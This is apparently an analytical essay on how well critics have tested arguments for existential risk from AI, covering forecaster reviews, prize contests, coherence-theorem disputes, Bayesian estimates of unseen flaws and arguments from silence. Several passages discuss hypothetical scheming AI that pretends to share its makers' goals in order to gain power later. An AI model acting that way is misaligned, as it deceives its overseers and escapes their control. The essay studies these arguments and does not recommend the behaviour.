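The superforecasters did their first reviews alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that they found his first three premises more likely than he did. Multiplied together, those premises come to 42% on their numbers and 21% on his, while the last three come to 0.5% on theirs and 25% on his. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, which concern what would happen once people can build powerful AI systems and find safe ones much harder to make. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise,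 which they put at 40% and he put at 95%, as largely a question of ethics rather than prediction.

He moved towards them only "somewhat". Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about distant decades, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He also noted that lower numbers from them had to reduce his estimate if higher ones would have raised it. But a result he expected can't move him far. Suppose he had been 80% sure that their numbers would be lower, and would have gone from 5% to 9% if they weren't. Conservation of expected evidence then requires him to drop to 4% on seeing lower numbers, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.

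### Grace's list

Most of the reviewers worked from a report Open Philanthropy had given them. Katja Grace wrote her counterarguments in August 2022 on her own initiative, listing the holes that occurred to her. She says she hadn't reviewed the literature. This has an advantage, since proponents' replies hadn't discouraged her from raising any objection, but it also makes her more likely to repeat one that others had answered.

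Besides her doubts about goal-directed machines, she attacks the premise that their goals would be disastrous. People differ in their values, and even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and an AI system whose values fell within it would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to some other human. A proponent has to show that imperfect training would produce a larger error than people can tolerate, and nobody knows how large an error that is.

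Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. If a machine had every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future by repeating one perfect moment endlessly. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. She grants one serious exception. A system that understood its situation might pretend to have the goals its trainers wanted, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

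She adds that a machine needs long-term goals to be dangerous. A machine whose main goal is to win its current timed chess game has no reason to spend time gathering resources.

In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel had used face recognition to make nearly the same point about preferences, and had recommended Grace's writing on sudden leaps in capability, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Both also took the risk seriously and worked in the small community that produced the arguments, so they were well informed but perhaps likely to share some of the proponents' assumptions.

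### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered some of the largest rewards ever for criticism of AI risk arguments. The fund estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do any job a person can do, as cheaply. Anyone whose published analysis moved the fund's estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. A critique that the fund came to consider the standard one would win $200,000 even if it didn't change the estimate. The fund named critiques from 2011, 2012 and 2021 as examples of past work that might have qualified.

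People sometimes said that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AI but couldn't be bothered to, and the fund hoped a large prize would show whether this was true. If the contest had run its course without a winner, that would have been good evidence against an obvious flaw, but weaker than it sounds, because the fund's staff would have judged whether their own minds had changed after they and their colleagues had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the area. The staff knew this looked bad, so they arranged for a panel of superforecasters to award smaller prizes to entrants the staff had wrongly passed over.

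The test was never completed, because FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had helped run it, wrote that payment now seemed very unlikely. A critic who started a long piece in October would have lost the prospect of payment before the piece was due. Grace's list appears on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* tag page, but she dated it about three weeks before the fund announced the prize, so the money can't have prompted it.

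Open Philanthropy (2022) then promised a smaller contest, partly so that people's work for the first one wouldn't go to waste. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe, and offered a total of $225,000 to six winners. Schukraft reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The prize money therefore averaged about $1,700 per submission, which may be enough to get someone to polish an essay but is low pay for months of research.

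One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial market prices don't reflect an expectation of transformative AI, safe or otherwise, within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued against using human evolution as evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly grow beyond its makers' control. Among the winners of smaller prizes, David Wheaton argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default, and Alex Bates put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1.6%. Bates had first written his essay for the Future Fund's contest.

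Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse every claim in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. One of the organisers said the essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much. He said it was no surprise that the winners were more skeptical than the judges, who had been looking for challenges to their own worldview. For the same reason, readers can't infer from the list of winners which side had the better arguments. The judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if people develop AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so an essay that persuaded one judge might have argued for what another already believed.

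### Making forecasters argue

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, says they worked individually and in groups over four stages, with incentives for accurate prediction, among other things.

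*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.4%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2%. The experts included specialists in other risks as well as in AI. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that the participants still rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The two groups continued to disagree after having months to try to persuade each other.

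The best challenge was, oddly, a set of low numerical forecasts from a tournament. A low forecast doesn't show which premise is false, so a proponent can't answer it, and it can't be a refutation by the definition used here. It may still contain information. Carlsmith suspects that forecasters' main advantage is in how they weigh considerations, which is harder to put into words than the considerations themselves. But the tournament was a shallow search for flaws in one argument, because AI was only one of its subjects. One participant later recalled that it was tedious to reword the same skepticism for question after question, and that the exercise felt a bit like a poll designed to push people towards an answer.

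A follow-up in April and May 2023 was much more thorough. The institute recruited eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the worried participants, all of whom were domain experts. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Neither side moved far towards the other.

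Few skeptics have put so many recorded hours into the subject, and these had informed opponents to correct their misunderstandings. But the organisers wanted to find out why the two groups disagreed, which is a different task from finding a false premise. A skeptic could do everything they asked by explaining which future events would change her mind. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the fact that neither side changed its position. It counts a little against the argument having an obvious flaw, since eleven motivated skeptics had weeks to point one out and their opponents stayed worried, and equally against the argument being so good that anyone who studies it must accept it.

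### A critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that proponents of AI risk have no standard argument for a critic to answer, and they treat Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book as the nearest thing to one. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin with critics' accusation that their work threatens the world. They therefore had a strong motive to find a flaw in the book's argument, and also a motive to believe they had found one.

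The book holds that training makes AI systems' motives alien to ours, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and his co-founders object that evolution can shape behaviour only through the genome, which stores very little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since children who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. That comparison is also imperfect, because children bring inherited social instincts to their upbringing, but the objection still weakens the analogy with evolution. Pope had won his prize two years earlier for criticizing a related use of evolution, so at least two careful critics have now challenged this part of the argument.

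Barnett and his co-founders also dispute the claim that humanity will get only one try. They see a long continuum between an AI system that is powerless and one that could defeat everyone. They put Microsoft near the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world either. They think developers would be able to find and fix problems as systems moved along that continuum. Garfinkel made a similar point in 2020, saying milder failures would probably come before extreme ones. As evidence, the co-founders note how much more controllable chatbots had become by GPT-5. That evidence describes the systems of 2025, and newer ones may strengthen or weaken the case.

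Barnett and colleagues' most important charge for this question is the one in their title. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then declared that their theory had been compatible with these facts all along. If that's right, critics never had a fixed claim to refute, and their failure to refute it is no evidence that it's true. But Barnett and colleagues overstate the charge. They also say that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. A theory that makes a wrong prediction has failed a test, so it can't also be untestable. A fairer complaint is that its proponents haven't said clearly enough what it predicts we would see before a system becomes dangerous.

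Somebody reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew several replies. One commenter said there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, so critics who demand experimental evidence now are asking for something that wouldn't exist yet even if the argument were right. Another thought that "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, and that the critics should have strengthened the argument in this way before attacking it. This second reply repairs the argument rather than defending it, because it drops one of the book's claims and keeps the conclusion.

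### Do people look harder for arguments on one side?

Between Garfinkel's talk and this critique, most of the detailed criticism came from people who were close to the proponents or whom the proponents' funders had paid. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, thinks this distorts the debate. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he says that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing arguments for AI risk, and that no community has spent as much looking for arguments against it. He puts the chance of doom at around 10% himself, and he is criticizing the confidence of people who put it at 80%.

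He quotes a discussion in which his colleagues at Samotsvety, a forecasting group, compare AI risk with Christian apologetics. More people work full-time on defending Christianity than on attacking it, so a fair-minded reader who compares the two literatures may find the defence better even if it's wrong. Similarly, somebody who first thinks AI risk is nonsense won't usually spend years becoming its leading critic. If proponents pressed her for reasons, she might give poor ones that they would refute, even though she might have found much better ones after years of work. His colleagues also concede that evolutionary biologists once had similar resources for answering creationists, so an imbalance of effort doesn't show that the favoured side is mistaken.

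Sempere has also heard proponents say that each newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting their argument and that they can persuade each one individually. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty skeptics each have a different objection, and that after the proponents' best reply each objection still has an independent 10% chance of being fatal. Each skeptic may be persuaded, because she thinks the argument has a 90% chance of surviving her objection. But the chance that all twenty objections fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The proponents could therefore persuade all twenty skeptics of an argument that is probably flawed, because nobody has considered the objections together.

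Sempere also describes feeling social pressure to fully accept Soares's argument that Carlsmith's method biases people towards low estimates. He would have preferred to give some weight to the bias and some to the possibility that a catastrophe really does require many separate things to go wrong.

A commenter with a much higher estimate of the risk replied that more effort had probably gone into arguments against AI risk than into arguments for it, but that the effort was shallower. People look for different things when they want to win an argument at the office or write an editorial than when they work on a problem full-time. He thought the imbalance mattered less by now, because the thousandth argument found on a subject is unlikely to be as important as the tenth. He also thought that effective altruists search for flaws in their own views more readily than apologists do.

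People who give this reply concede, in its first half, most of what matters for the detection probability. Someone who has read only a summary can find only the flaws visible in it, so a thousand editorials by such readers will repeat the same ones. The point about diminishing returns is reasonable, but it applies separately to each kind of search, and skeptics may have raised a thousand quick objections while doing little of the slower kind of search. Even in the 2023 collaboration, eleven skeptics at the median of 80 hours each would have spent 880 hours, which is less than half of one person's working year.

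The commenter's best point is that proponents criticise their own side's arguments. Garfinkel, Grace and several of Carlsmith's reviewers belonged to or worked near the community that takes AI risk seriously, and they produced some of the most detailed objections on record. Outsiders contributed less, particularly in scholarly journals. Insiders can find a bad inference as well as anyone, but they may miss an assumption that drew them to the subject.

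### Rating the searches

The ratings below are rough judgements. Effort means time spent on AI risk arguments specifically. Competence covers both knowledge of AI and skill at finding faults in arguments. A search rates highly on independence if its critics probably don't share blind spots with proponents or with other critics in the table. Some rows share critics, which makes them less independent. Garfinkel appears in two rows and superforecasters in three. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, asked for the reviews of his report, ran the second contest, paid for the collaboration and gave the tournament a prize. It deserves credit for paying people to disagree with it, but its staff helped choose many of the critics. No search rates highly in every column. The search with the largest reward collapsed before anyone could collect it.

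| Search | Effort | Competence | Independence | Incentive to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel's talk and interview, 2018–2020 | Moderate: one person with other projects | High on concepts, lower on technical matters | Low | Weak: no reward beyond reputation |
| Reviews of Carlsmith's report, from 2021 | Moderate to high: twelve public reviews, some very detailed | High | Moderate: the funder chose the reviewers, but their objections varied | Moderate: the funder asked for objections |
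| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Low for AI: many other risks to cover | High at forecasting, mixed on AI | High | Moderate: rewards for accuracy, not for finding flaws |
| Grace's counterarguments, 2022 | Moderate: a long list, without a literature review | High | Low | Weak |
| Future Fund contest, 2022 | Unclear: it ended early | Mixed: open to anyone | Moderate: open entry, but the fund judged | Very strong at first, then none |
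| Open Philanthropy contest, 2023 | Moderate: 135 submissions of varying depth | Mixed, high among the winners | Moderate | Moderate: large prizes, long odds |
| Superforecasters' reviews, 2023 | Moderate: 21 people, alone and then together | High at forecasting, mixed on AI | High | Weak to moderate |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | High: a median of 80 hours per skeptic | High | Moderate to high | Moderate: the aim was to explain disagreement |
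| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Moderate: one essay on one book | High on machine learning | Moderate: outside the proponents' camp, but some objections were familiar | Strong, with a stake in the answer |

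## How long have flaws in AI risk arguments gone unnoticed?

Another way to judge how well people have searched for flaws in an argument is to count the years it took someone to expose a flaw we now know about. Two claims in the case for AI risk have a clear enough history for this. One is that mathematical theorems show how advanced AI systems will behave. The other is that AI systems will probably scheme against their makers, because there are far more ways to be a schemer than not to be one.

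### What the coherence theorems prove

One reason Grace lists for expecting goal-directed machines is that "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently. These arguments rely on expected utility theory. An agent maximises expected utility if it behaves as though it gave every outcome a score, weighted each score by the outcome's probability, and chose the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent does this exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

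- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

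The proof doesn't cover what happens to an agent that breaks the axioms. For that, people relied on a further claim, that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of losing resources for nothing. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) traces this claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky later wrote that a large family of coherence theorems supported the same conclusion. In one of his examples, a traveller pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If each trip costs $50, he ends up where he started with $150 less.

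A very capable machine would stop making such mistakes, so proponents inferred that it would end up maximising expected utility. Many then inferred that it would seek power and resist attempts to shut it down.

### Sixteen years from claim to correction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the last of these inferences in 2018 by pointing out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches, but nobody would expect it to seize power. That a machine maximises some utility function therefore doesn't show that it pursues goals in the worrying sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, calls his argument "technically sound" but says he missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

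In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019), Richard Ngo asks what the machine's preferences are about. If they are about whole histories of the world, he argues, the traveller may simply like going round in circles, and no behaviour can count as incoherent. If they are about the state of the world at one moment, the traveller never returns to the same state, because he is older and has new memories.

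Some sensible goals also can't be judged from the state of the world at a single moment. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. Ngo concluded that people should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident in the two definitions but stood by the overall argument.

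Neither Shah nor Ngo challenged the claim that an agent exposes itself to pointless losses unless it maximises expected utility. Shah's post repeated the claim, and so did *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), which argued against Shah. Thornley quotes both in a list of fourteen papers, posts and talks that he says contain this error.

He found the error by checking what the theorems prove. Several, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, link a set of axioms to expected utility and don't involve losses. The Dutch book results show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to cost her money, but they constrain her beliefs and not her preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

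Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose a woman can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If it doesn't, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. A trader could try to exploit this by offering her the album for her egg, and then a slightly damaged egg for the album. She has no preference against either trade, so she might accept both and end up with a worse egg than she started with.

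She can protect herself by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the perfect egg, so she refuses the damaged one and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. So an agent can fail to maximise expected utility without ever losing something for nothing.

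The error was corrected sixteen years after Omohundro's paper, and difficult mathematics doesn't explain the delay. Thornley says that anyone could have spotted the error by looking up the theorems. One of his commenters cited the economist Robert Aumann, who had discussed incomplete preferences in 1962. Omohundro had even based part of his derivation on a 1987 paper whose author assumed every axiom except independence.

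Suppose a flaw of this kind has a 1 in 16 chance of being found each year, so the average wait is sixteen years. The probability that it stays hidden for five years is then (15/16)^5, or about 0.72. If an argument started with a 50% chance of being sound, five years without a refutation would raise that chance to only 58%. A single case isn't enough to establish the yearly rate, and the sample is biased towards short waits because it excludes flaws that nobody has found yet.

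### What the defenders replied

Many of the replies to Thornley were about terminology. Some commenters said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result obviously is a coherence theorem. One compared the post to denying that voting has impossibility theorems because their assumptions don't always hold. Another objection was that nobody had claimed every advanced AI would maximise expected utility in every situation. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, namely that theorems show any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will lose out needlessly in at least one situation.

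One commenter tried to supply the missing theorem. The commenter assumed that an agent with no preference between two goods would accept a swap in either direction, so the swaps could be chosen to complete a money pump. Combined with the complete class theorem, the commenter argued, this gave a coherence theorem and made the post's thesis false. But an agent following Thornley's rule would object to some of those swaps. The commenter also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent and yet never lost out, but the commenter and Thornley didn't agree on what such an example would have to contain.

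A better reply was that an agent that always respects its past choices builds up a record of them, so its preferences may come to look complete from outside. Another participant agreed that this would happen after enough varied choices, but said the agent might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

Thornley also partly conceded one objection. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing. He replied that an agent who knew which trades were coming would take A at once. He then said he had become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume advanced AI would know this, so there might be reason to expect transitive preferences after all. This weakens his main argument a little, since his proof about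 the rule uses the same assumption.

The claim that the cited theorems show an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses can fairly be called refuted, though at least one commenter never accepted this. People still dispute whether capable systems will tend to behave like maximisers. A commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as though it picked one of several utility functions at random and then maximised it, and Thornley said this roughly matched a published theorem. Such an agent might still behave much like a maximiser. AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* lists a later post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem", so people were still trying to prove results of this kind.

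Defenders now also argue that because developers grade AI systems on results, training should penalise a system that wastes effort going round in circles. This seems a better argument than the original, but it is a claim about how people train machines, so experiments can count against it. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports an informal experiment suggesting that animals, people, organisations and machine learning models become less coherent as they become smarter. "Coherent" there means pursuing a consistent goal, which is a looser requirement than satisfying the four axioms.

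Grace points out that even a real pressure towards coherence might not move a system in any particular direction. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the conflict and lowers its value for oranges to match pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. She suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but doesn't know.

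The basic case for AI risk can hold without the coherence theorems, because Grace's other reasons for expecting goal-directed machines don't depend on them. If losing the theorems lowers the probability of the first of the three steps from 0.8 to 0.7, the probability of a bad future falls from 0.51 to 0.45.

### The counting argument for scheming

A schemer is an AI system that pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith examined the case for expecting schemers in a 2023 report. One argument is that a schemer could want almost anything, since nearly any goal gives it a reason to behave well until it is free to act. A system that isn't scheming must have benign motives, a much narrower class. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

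*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (27 February 2024), Belrose and Pope tried to debunk this reasoning. They argued that it would also predict that nearly every neural network overfits badly, meaning that it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, because vastly more of the ways to fit the training examples fail on new ones than succeed. In practice, networks rarely overfit badly. Belrose and Pope also objected to treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, since the result depends on how one divides them up. Counting goals makes schemers overwhelmingly likely, while counting only two kinds of system, schemers and non-schemers, puts the chance at 50%.

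The number of possible schemer goals can affect how likely training is to produce a schemer, but a training preference for benign goals can outweigh it. Suppose there are 1,000 schemer goals and 10 benign ones, and training is 1,000 times likelier to produce any given benign goal than any given schemer goal. The odds are then 10 to 1 against a schemer. If training favoured each benign goal by a factor of only ten, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of a schemer. The dispute therefore depends on which goals training favours and by how much, and counting the goals doesn't reveal this.

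Carlsmith welcomed the critique and said that theoretical arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention. He added that the critique didn't cover all the main arguments for expecting schemers. Other replies distinguished two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, every goal is equally likely. In the "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone learns more. One commenter who disagreed with parts of the critique still thought the strict version was very weak and the hazy one was stronger, but also weak.

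Another reply was that networks rarely overfit today because engineers spent years learning how to prevent it. Before they had those techniques, they would have been right to expect overfitting, and nobody yet has comparable techniques against scheming. This reply doesn't seem to me decisive either way on its own, because it doesn't show how much of the success came from technique and how much from the networks themselves.

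The counting argument is still disputed. Few people in the exchange defended the strict version, and the hazy version has not been refuted, though its critics remain unconvinced.

The critique came about three months after Carlsmith's report, compared with sixteen years for the coherence claim. One likely reason is that Carlsmith had written the argument out and named it, which gave critics a specific version to address. But the general idea was older, and the delay is longer if measured from when it first appeared. Garfinkel had already used a comparison with aeroplane windows in 2020 to object to counting possible designs.

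### Scoring a repaired argument

Proponents who switch from appealing to theorems to appealing to training may save their conclusion, but they are making a new argument. The original is flawed and should get no further credit for having survived critics. Readers should judge the new argument separately, because its premise about training starts with no record of surviving criticism.

Repairing an argument can also introduce new weaknesses. If proponents used to say that advanced AI will certainly maximise expected utility and now say that it faces some pressure to do so, the new premise is more likely to be true but gives less support to the conclusion. If they add a premise, the argument depends on one more claim that could be false.

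Repeated repairs are also evidence about how reliable the people making the arguments are. Armstrong counts continual patching as a sign of a flaw, and Garfinkel has warned about conclusions that stay fixed while the justifications for them shift. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a group's arguments are sound 70% of the time or 20% of the time. She should give its first argument a 45% chance of being sound. If critics refute it, and they are equally good at exposing flaws in both kinds of group, the odds that the group's arguments are sound 70% of the time fall from even to 3 to 8. She should then give the repaired version a 34% chance of being sound. After a second refutation, she should give the next version a 26% chance.

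These numbers assume that each version is a fresh attempt. A repair that fixes the only weak premise in an otherwise well-tested argument deserves more than 34%, and one devised quickly to escape an objection may deserve less. It also matters who made the repair, because two proponents may have held different arguments all along, and a critic who refutes one argument may mistake the other for a repair.

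Critics also repair their arguments. A commenter showed Thornley that his rule leads to bad choices after an unlucky gamble. An agent that turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and then loses, should accept something slightly worse than X if that would still improve its position, but the rule forbids this. Thornley limited the rule to cases in which the agent has resolved no uncertainty since turning X down. By the standard just described, his original rule failed, and the narrower one needs a new check.

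### Estimating the flaws nobody has seen

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. The same method can estimate how many valid objections to an argument remain undiscovered. Suppose one panel of critics lists 12 valid objections, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first panel found 6 of the second panel's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of what there is to find. If its 12 objections are 60% of the total, the total is

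12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The panels have listed 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different objections between them, so about 4 remain unseen.

With lists this short, small changes in the counts can change the estimate a lot. If a judge decides that two of the objections counted as shared are really different, only 4 are shared, the estimated total rises to 30, and 12 remain unseen. Someone also has to decide which objections are valid. Including mistaken objections usually makes the estimate too high, because panels are less likely to raise the same ones.

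A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of flaws is too low when both panels of critics tend to notice the same ones. The estimate falls as the overlap between their lists grows, whether they overlap because they have found most of the flaws or because they notice the same things. Suppose an argument has 30 flaws, 10 of them easy to see and 20 hard. One panel finds 9 easy flaws and 3 hard ones, and the other finds 8 easy flaws and 2 hard ones. If their findings are independent within each group, they should share about 7.2 easy flaws and 0.3 hard ones, or 7.5 in all. The estimated total is then 12 × 10 / 7.5 = 16. The panels have listed about 14.5 flaws between them, so the estimate implies that one or two remain, when the true number is more than 15. Flaws that neither panel could see don't affect the estimate.

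Published critiques of AI risk are often correlated more directly, because one draws on another. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also attacks the counting argument, but it quotes at length from a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, so their agreement is no evidence of how many flaws remain. Ngo's post began from Shah's objection, so anyone comparing those two critiques of coherence in 2019 would have found a large overlap and might have concluded that few flaws were left to find, four years before Thornley checked the theorems.

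Whether any unseen objection is fatal also matters more than how many there are. Suppose none of the 16 known objections is fatal. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, then gives a 1 in 18 chance that the next one is fatal and a 4 in 21 chance, or about 19%, that at least one of the next four is. These estimates assume that the unseen objections resemble the known ones. The unseen objections may be more serious if they went unnoticed because they concern an assumption that every critic shared.

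## What does it show when proponents leave a critique unanswered?

Proponents of AI risk arguments have never replied to some detailed, public objections. A critic may take the silence as an admission that they have no answer, while a proponent may go on saying that nobody has refuted the argument. The definition of a refutation used here seems to help the proponent, because it requires competent readers to accept the objection after hearing the reply. Without a reply, no objection could meet that condition, so proponents could keep any argument unrefuted by ignoring its critics. Readers can avoid this absurd result by testing the objection against the best reply that anybody has offered or that they can think of themselves. Until they have done that, they shouldn't conclude that the objection has failed.

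Proponents' silence may be evidence that a critique is right, but it can be strong evidence only if they noticed the critique, could have answered it if it were wrong, and had some reason to answer in public.

### When silence is informative

Historians face a similar problem when an ancient author doesn't mention an event. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew split the inference that the event didn't happen into three questions, which Milstead (2018) reports in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*: how likely the author was to notice the event if it happened, how likely he was to write it down if he noticed it, and how likely the record was to survive and be known to historians if he wrote it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that historians would have a record if the event happened.

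If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.73, and the lack of a record raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each has a probability of 0.67, the product is 0.30, and the lack of a record raises it only to 59%. An argument from silence can therefore be weak even when each step is more likely than not.

A critique can seem unanswered because the proponent never noticed it, because they noticed it but didn't publish an answer, or because the reader hasn't come across the answer. People often forget the first possibility. *Is Empathy Just Another Feeling That Can Be Suppressed* (2014), a post on the blog Secular Frontier, criticises another blogger, Barry Arrington, for drawing a conclusion from his opponents' silence without ruling out that they had never seen his challenge.

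McGrew's questions also show why secondhand silence is such weak evidence. Milstead applies them to Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius doesn't report that Papias mentioned them. For such a report to reach us, Papias had to notice the gospels' standing and write about it, and his work had to survive. Eusebius then had to notice what Papias wrote and report it, and his own work had to survive. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.6, the chance of all six is about 5%, so the silence is almost no evidence. A reader who believes nobody has answered a critique because a survey of the debate mentions no answer is reasoning as Cassels did.

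Some historians set a stricter standard. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, describes conditions that John Lange collected in 1966 for treating a writer's silence about an event as evidence. The writer must have meant to list every event of that kind and could not have overlooked this one. A proponent's page of replies to objections might meet these conditions if it claims to be complete, but a podcast interview wouldn't. Duncan also discusses the Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog's silence suggests that it knew the horse thief. He points out that the dog might have been asleep, or drugged like the stable boy, and that nobody in the story raises either possibility.

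### People who ignore a direct question

A politician who ignores a question put to her face has almost certainly noticed it. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, model this kind of silence with a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that influence it. Their variables are whether a claim is true, whether the person has the expertise to know, what she believes, which way she is biased and how strongly, and how important it is for her to be accurate. In its simplest form, the network follows these rules:

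- An expert believes the truth, and a person without expertise has no belief either way.
- A person with little bias says what she believes, and says nothing if she has no belief.
- A strongly biased person says what she wants others to believe if accuracy matters little.
- If accuracy matters a lot, a strongly biased person says what she wants others to believe only if she believes it herself. Otherwise she stays silent.

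An observer can therefore read a person's silence as a sign that she would like to make a claim but doesn't think it's true. Suppose the claim is 50% likely to be true, and there is an 80% chance each that she is strongly biased, that she leans towards the claim, that she is an expert and that she is in a setting where accuracy matters. By the network's rules, she will stay silent with a probability of 0.27 if the claim is true and 0.58 if it is false, so her silence lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 32%. If the chance that she is an expert is only 20%, the probability of the claim falls only to 47%, because she may not know whether it is true. If the chance that she is an expert stays at 80% but the chance that accuracy matters is only 20%, it falls to 36%.

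The 325 British participants in Study 1 read eight short dialogues about a politician in an invented country who ignored a question about a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament, and was questioned either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reform had made the nation wealthier or whether it had worsened the nation's debt. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, what someone who heard about the silence should believe.

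Participants took silence about the good news as a sign that it was false, and silence about the bad news as a sign that it was true. Both inferences were stronger for the minister and for questions in Parliament. A second group of 49 people had estimated how biased, expert and constrained such politicians would be. When Young and colleagues put these estimates into the network, its predictions accounted for 98.14% of the variance in the average ratings. The fit is very close, but there were only eight averages, and they don't show how much individual participants differed. The result also shows how people interpret silence rather than how much evidence the silence of real politicians provides.

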